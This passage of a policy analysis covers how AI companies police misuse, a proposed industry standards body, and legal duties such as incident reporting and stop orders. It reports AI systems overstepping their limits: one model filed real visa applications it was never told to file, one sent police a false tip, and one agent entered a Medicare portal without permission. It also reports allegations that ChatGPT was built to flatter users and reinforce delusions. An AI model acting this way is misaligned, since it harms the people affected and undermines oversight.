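The planned Standards Authority comes closest to covering misuse. 李 lists four likely tasks: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, working out how labs should fulfill their earlier promises, and accrediting independent auditors. The reporting rules could apply to misuse, depending on what counts as an incident, and so could the accreditation of auditors, depending on what they examine.

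### What the body would need

A minimum standard for detection would be the most useful addition. Outsiders don't know how many misusers a company has, but inspectors could estimate the share it catches by using test accounts. For example, they could open 200 accounts that imitate scams the police have already documented, without warning the company's fraud team. If the company closed 120 of them within two weeks, it would have caught 60%, and its true rate for scams like these would probably be between 53% and 67%. The inspectors could also open 200 accounts that behave like those of crime novelists, security testers and users of companion apps, and count how many the company wrongly closes.

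The method would have weaknesses. Inspectors can't defraud real victims to make an account convincing, and criminals change their methods. Companies might also learn to spot the test accounts, as social media platforms probably knew when the EU was testing them. Inspectors would need to vary the accounts and spread them over the year.

The body should also help companies warn one another about people they have banned. If a scammer uses five companies in turn and each takes ten days to catch him, he can work for 50 days. If a warning from the first lets each of the others catch him in one day, he can work for only 14.

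AI companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into AI systems, and dangerous capabilities. That agreement clearly covers a new way to get past a model's safeguards, but less obviously covers a romance scammer's payment details or front companies. Anthropic did tell other labs about the dating-app studio, but occasional voluntary sharing is less dependable than a requirement to share.

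It would not be useful for companies to share every ban. If one in 1,000 of Anthropic's 63,000 daily bans justified warning the other members, Anthropic would send 63 warnings a day. If 5% of those were mistaken, every member company would come to suspect about three innocent customers a day. A warning should therefore include evidence, and the company that receives it should check its own records before banning anyone. The person affected should be able to get the warning corrected in one place instead of appealing to each company.

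Incident reports would show the standards body where self-policing had failed. Companies would need to report serious misuse that they missed, wrongful bans that badly hurt a customer, and cases in which managers overruled staff who wanted to call the police. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points to aviation, where reporting works partly because it is separate from liability, and where accident investigators are independent of both the airlines and their regulator. AI companies could have the same protection from liability when they report incidents, as long as they were still penalized for hiding incidents or failing to look for them.

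Finally, the body needs inspectors who can see account records, and penalties that cost more than a company saves by being careless. Stan writes that the Standards Authority's enforcement powers "have not been set out". A voluntary body can expel a member, but that hurts only if membership is worth something. It would be worth more if banks, insurers or government departments refused to buy AI services from non-members.

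Hassabis's final step would create a much stronger penalty, the loss of the American market, but only for companies whose models fail a test, so a company with a safe model and a careless fraud team would pass. Even if the penalty also covered poor policing, the body would need milder penalties, such as fines, published findings and extra inspections at the company's expense, as in the enforcement pyramid.

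### Why one study ranks self-regulation last

Ansari examined 20 ways to control AI while people are using it, from identity checks to off-switches, and rated how useful each would be in four settings. A "lever" is a central tool in a given setting, a "supporting" tool adds some protection, and an "irrelevant" one is not currently useful there. A "blocked" tool needs something the setting cannot provide.

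| Setting | Lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms and AI marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| National law | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| International agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Industry self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Self-regulation ranks last because an industry group cannot force anyone outside it to comply. Its only means of influence is getting companies to expose the reasoning a model writes before answering, a practice that competitors can agree on more easily than a legislature can define. The big companies already use most of the 12 supporting tools, so a joint promise to use them would mainly formalize existing practice.

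These ratings don't fully apply to the planned Standards Authority. Ansari defines self-regulation as companies regulating themselves without independent certification, and accepts that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise the ratings. The Standards Authority intends to accredit auditors. The ratings are also one person's judgments. A second rater checked how ready seven of the 20 tools were to use, but nobody rechecked the ratings for the four settings.

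The change in definition may not matter much for misuse, though. The three blocked tools are technical ways to prove which model ran or how it produced an answer, and such proof does little to help the victim of a dating scam. Tools that matter more for scams include identity checks, access controls, filters on a model's answers, limits on how fast a customer can use the model, and the ability to cut off a customer's access. Ansari rates all five as levers under national law and on cloud platforms, but only as supporting under self-regulation.

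Writing down existing practice could still help, because the CCDH and CNN tests found wide differences between chatbots. A common minimum could bring the worst companies closer to the best, but only if the worst had to meet it.

### Who would stay outside?

According to 李, the organizers don't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments. Meta's and Perplexity's chatbots both did badly in the CCDH and CNN tests. Perplexity builds products on other developers' models, so it might never count as a frontier lab. xAI, the company behind Grok's sexualized images, is not one of the three organizers.

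A threshold based on ability makes sense for biological weapons, where the most capable models are the most worrying, but many scams can be run with less advanced models. Hassabis would exempt every model below the threshold, including some that can write convincing love letters for romance scams. A body concerned with misuse should also cover companies based on how many people use their services and what those services do, so that a popular image generator would be included even if it performed poorly at science.

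Cloud platforms could extend the body's reach, because businesses often rent models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which can monitor or cut off a customer whichever company made the model. Ansari describes how Google's cloud service checks images sent to Claude for suspected child abuse, separately from Anthropic's checks. If the cloud companies accepted common rules on misuse, a developer that refused to join would find it harder to sell a poorly policed service through them.

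### Who would control the rules?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those labs writing them. According to Axios, smaller companies worry because the big labs already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated approval process, while start-ups don't. Both Gomez and the companies he accuses have a commercial interest in the argument.

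The opposite danger is that members write lax rules. The NASD protected Nasdaq's dealers in this way while under SEC supervision, which the Standards Authority would not even have. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* focuses on how to make labs decide in the public interest. A majority of public members, funding that companies cannot withhold and inspectors they do not choose would all help.

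The people under discussion for senior posts show how hard it will be to make the body independent. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Another, Beth Barnes, runs METR, which investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Both have rare expertise, and 李 notes that the organizers had not approached everyone on the list. But anyone who took such a job would need to give up ties to the companies the body inspects.

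### What competition law allows

Competitors can break the law by agreeing not to deal with someone, even for a respectable reason. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member. It gave him no reason and no hearing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that the exchange had violated competition law, although Congress had made it responsible for regulating its members.

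An agreement among AI companies to refuse everyone on a shared list could raise the same problem, particularly if the list included a competitor of one of them. It is safer for companies to share evidence and each decide whom to refuse. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Fraud warnings are similar, but they would need to leave out prices, customers' contracts and release plans.

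Companies can also use standards to shut out rivals. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. The proposal to approve it failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel interests were not immune from liability. An AI standards body could reduce this risk by opening its votes to smaller companies and giving reasons for its rules.

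Government oversight would also help here. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix their members' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given the SEC the power to review them. A private body with no public supervisor could not count on the same treatment, so the three companies would lose some legal protection as well as the public backstop if they went ahead without the government.

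### Models that anyone can download

Testing before release matters more for downloadable models because bans don't work on them and their developers can't prevent much misuse after release. Hassabis's proposal would cover them if they reached his threshold, whatever country they came from. The United States could stop companies from selling a foreign model that failed the tests, but it would struggle to stop people from copying the file.

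Stricter policing by the body's members could still reduce harm if it pushed criminals to downloadable models that were less useful to them or more expensive to run than the members' own. Ansari expects downloadable models to keep closing the gap with the best commercial ones. If they do, this benefit would shrink, and checks by banks, app stores and phone companies would matter more, because scammers need to reach their victims and collect their money whichever model writes the messages.

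## What legal duties stand behind AI companies' own policing?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their Standards Authority without government oversight, but AI companies already have some legal duties. Legislators wrote many of these duties to address a different danger, that of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes.

In May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) discusses new federal guidance under which this looks like a "control incident", because the model took significant steps nobody had told it to take. The guidance is voluntary, and it treats actions that an adversary directs as a separate problem. The dating-app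 studio would fall outside the guidance, since Claude wrote the messages its customer ordered.

The table sorts seven duties by whether they were law in early December 2026.

| Duty | Already law | Proposed or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | California and the EU; New York and Illinois have also passed laws | US Congress, Australia, UK |
| Identify customers | China | US |
| Warn police of threats | EU, for hosting services; US, for child sexual abuse only | Canada |
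| Admit independent testers | EU, in part | California, US Congress, Australia, UK |
| Obey a stop order | EU | California, US Congress, UK |
| Protect whistleblowers | California and the EU | US Congress, UK |
| Pay for harm | General consumer and injury law, which courts are still applying to AI | US Congress, UK |

Britain has no law specifically on the safety of the most capable models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists ten gaps. Six match duties in the table: access to models, independent verification, incident reporting, a power to stop deployment, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. The other four are definitions of acceptable risk, controls on how companies train and use models internally, evidence of safety before release, and safeguards for models that cannot be withdrawn once released.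 The list omits identifying customers and warning the police, the duties that bear most directly on misuse. The committee suggests making it a crime to misuse a model for harm, but this would punish users without requiring companies to look for them.

### Reporting incidents

A duty to report limits a company's freedom to choose which failures the public hears about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

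The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue is therefore $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

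California's definition leaves out most misuse. It covers certain cases in which a model escapes control or is stolen, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. A catastrophe counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. A romance scam run by people would not qualify, however many victims it had. State officials said even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU's definition is broader because it includes incidents that lead indirectly to a single death, so a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge might count if it happened in Europe.

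These deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so it could have met a 15-day deadline even though more than two months had passed since the tip. Companies therefore need a duty to look for incidents as well as report them.

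GovAI, a research organization, recommends extending the rules to near misses and testing a "safe harbor" that protects companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer explains that companies might need one because a useful report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. A safe harbor should cover the act of reporting but leave victims free to sue over the harm. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by reporting it.

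A White House task force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, but a task force statement is much weaker than a statute with penalties. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill on reporting models' dangerous capabilities. On November 19, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require incident reporting and add civil penalties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, says they were still seeking advice on the text.

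### Identifying customers

Banning a scammer's account does little if the scammer can open another the same afternoon. Since January 2023, China has required services that generate text, images or video to verify users' real identities before letting them publish through the service, for example by checking a phone number. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose no such general duty. One possible safeguard listed in the EU code is to give only vetted users access to a dangerous model.

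Kornbluh suggests that AI companies could be required to check who their customers are, as banks must. Checking everyone would be expensive and intrusive. If each check cost $2, a company with 10 million accounts would spend $20 million and hold 10 million people's identity details that hackers could steal. Checking only the 1% of accounts that resell access or send requests through their own software would cost $200,000. It would also cover the reseller networks that copied Claude, if resellers had to identify their own customers.

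A 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, also published by GovAI, would put the duty on companies that rent out computing power. This could reach some criminals who use downloadable models, because many people rent the chips that run them, but it would miss anyone with a good enough computer at home. Identity checks of either kind can also fail against front companies and stolen accounts, which the hackers and scammers in Anthropic's reports have already used.

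### Warning the police

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter months before the attack but did not call the police. Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that Canada's Bill C-34 reached the House of Commons on June 10. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and adopt crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Its effect depends largely on what those protocols must include, which could be a call to the police or only a helpline number on the screen.

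Pressure grew in September after reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would act in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026)).

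The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The threat does not have to be imminent, so the rule avoids the flaw in OpenAI's old policy. But lawyers can dispute whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting, and the Act does not require companies to monitor everything their users write.

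A broad duty to report could overwhelm the police. Suppose that each year 10,000 users of a chatbot write something violent enough to worry a reviewer, and ten of them go on to attack someone. If the company reported all 10,000 and each report took four hours to check, the police would need about 20 full-time officers to find the ten attackers. A stricter rule that produced 1,000 reports would need only two officers, but if those reports included only six of the attackers, the police would get no warning about the other four. These figures are invented, but real ones would let legislators choose a threshold with some idea of how many officers it would require and how many attackers it would miss.

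Privacy is a separate objection. People who fear a police visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some who would have accepted help. Companies might also report too much, as banks do. A law could reduce both problems by requiring a trained person to review each case, limiting how long the police may keep a report that leads nowhere, and having an outsider check a sample of reports.

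### Letting in independent testers

Outside testers usually need a company's permission. The EU code requires its signatories to bring in independent evaluators for models with serious risks, unless the model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find qualified evaluators. The Commission can also demand access and evaluate a model itself. SB 53 requires much less of large developers, who must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

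California has started to build a supply of inspectors through two recently signed laws, which set up a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. On November 18, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further recommendations that would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Kornbluh writes that state-licensed auditors would oversee the largest labs continuously. The recommendations still need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

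A license shows that an auditor is qualified, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to Gujarat's reform because, as Kornbluh reports, the government would assign testers to check models before release or wide internal use.

Another plan would station examiners inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares these examiners to the Defense Department staff who work in weapons manufacturers' plants. Kornbluh attributes a framework with the same hazard levels to Senator Mark Kelly. Resident examiners could keep watching for misuse after a model goes on sale, but a law would need strict rules on what they may do with customers' conversations.

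### Obeying a stop order

Self-policing fails when a company sees that a feature is being misused and leaves it running, as xAI did when it restricted Grok's sexualized images to paying customers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's recommendations include an emergency shutdown power, and the SAFE AI Act would give the federal government a similar power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

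Two earlier American proposals took a similar approach. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable steps against harm.

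Shutting down a whole model is rarely the right response to misuse. If a service has 100 million users and 10,000 of them are scammers, closing it would cut off 9,999 honest people for each scammer. A power to switch off one feature, or to make a company stop serving one reseller, would fill the middle of the enforcement pyramid.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make nude images of real people without their consent, and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide revenue. The ban applies regardless of a model's size or abilities, so it can cover a small app built on somebody else's model. Such a simple ban is workable only because these products have hardly any legitimate use. It wouldn't work against romance scams, because people also have honest reasons to write love letters.

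### Protecting staff who speak up

Outsiders learned about the argument inside OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooter because employees talked to a newspaper. Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this leaves out AI risks that are not yet illegal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

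California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. It also requires large developers to give staff a way to report anonymously inside the company. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. Neither law would clearly have helped an OpenAI employee who wanted to tell the police about one dangerous user. A school shooting with eight victims is far below California's catastrophic-risk threshold of 50, and no rule obviously required OpenAI to tell the police.

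Congress could protect reports about any serious danger to the public, including a company's failure to act on misuse it has found. The protection should cover reports to a regulator or the police but not the publication of customers' conversations, because customers have rights too.

### Paying for harm

Lawsuits can increase the share of the loss that a company expects to bear, without any regulator having to watch it.

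On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also allege that it helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings.

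The states claim that OpenAI broke consumer-protection laws by misleading people about these risks. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand concerns loss of control, so the suits cover both kinds of danger.

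OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system is perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The courts still have to decide whether OpenAI's statements misled anyone, whether ChatGPT's answers caused the injuries, and whether the company can defend those answers as protected speech. Even a complete victory for the states would do little for the people the dating apps targeted, because a consumer-protection case is about what a company told its customers, and those people were never Anthropic's customers.

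British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting bears more directly on self-policing, because it accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the police. It is one of 38 lawsuits the company faces in a US federal court, according to CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026). If the court finds that OpenAI had a duty to warn, other AI companies will probably refer many more users to the police. If it finds that banning the shooter's account was enough, they will have less reason to do so unless legislators require it.

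Lawsuits can be expensive enough to matter to companies. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states' suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, 18 times the largest fine Meta had expected for its scam ads. But fraud victims can sue the AI company only if they know which model the scammer used.

Developers can also use contracts to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says developers have far too much freedom to do this, and that those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. Kornbluh writes that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another House draft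 that would make it easier to sue developers. If a model were used in a scam, a court would still have to decide how much of it the developer should have foreseen.

### Can the rules keep up?

A detailed rule about AI can be out of date before it takes effect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to avoid this by requiring large developers to write and publish their own safety plans and penalizing those that break them. This resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no regulator has to approve the plan first, so a company can still promise very little.

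AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is stronger for model testing than for misuse. Fraud methods change, but a duty to let an inspector review a random sample of bans would need little updating when a new model came out.

Congress may override the state laws before technology makes them outdated. A House draft in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the Senate draft would also override them. The SAFE AI Act would instead set a minimum that states could exceed. Democrats are preparing bills on testing and liability for January, when they take control of both chambers (EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards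 and Liability* (2026)). They would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

Australia may act sooner. On November 10 its government announced six duties for leading developers, including rapid incident reports and independent evaluation, and a regulator that could penalize developers. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that legislation should follow in early 2027, but that the government had not published a bill or the size of the penalties. The government acted after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal without permission, which may explain why the duties focus on powerful models and barely cover fraudsters.

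### Small companies and downloadable models

A $2 million audit costs 0.02% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, and 20% if it is $10 million. SB 53 therefore reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the same audit would cost less than 0.4% of revenue. The exemption protects start-ups, but it also leaves out small services that cause a lot of misuse. A better approach to misuse would keep basic duties, such as answering complaints and preserving records, inexpensive and require audits only for services with many users or a poor track record.

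Legal duties are harder to apply to downloadable models. The Commons committee warns that these models are difficult to control once released, and that most leading developers are in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A stop order can end official downloads but cannot delete the copies people already have. Of the duties in the table, only testing before release works fully for these models, and only if the developer is within the law's jurisdiction.

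Governments can still regulate whoever turns the model into a service. A British minister told Parliament that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring chatbots under existing duties on illegal content, according to Westminster Brief. Rules like this and the EU's nudification ban can apply to an app or website regardless of which model it uses. A criminal who runs the model at home for his own use isn't providing a service that can be regulated, so the police still have to stop him.
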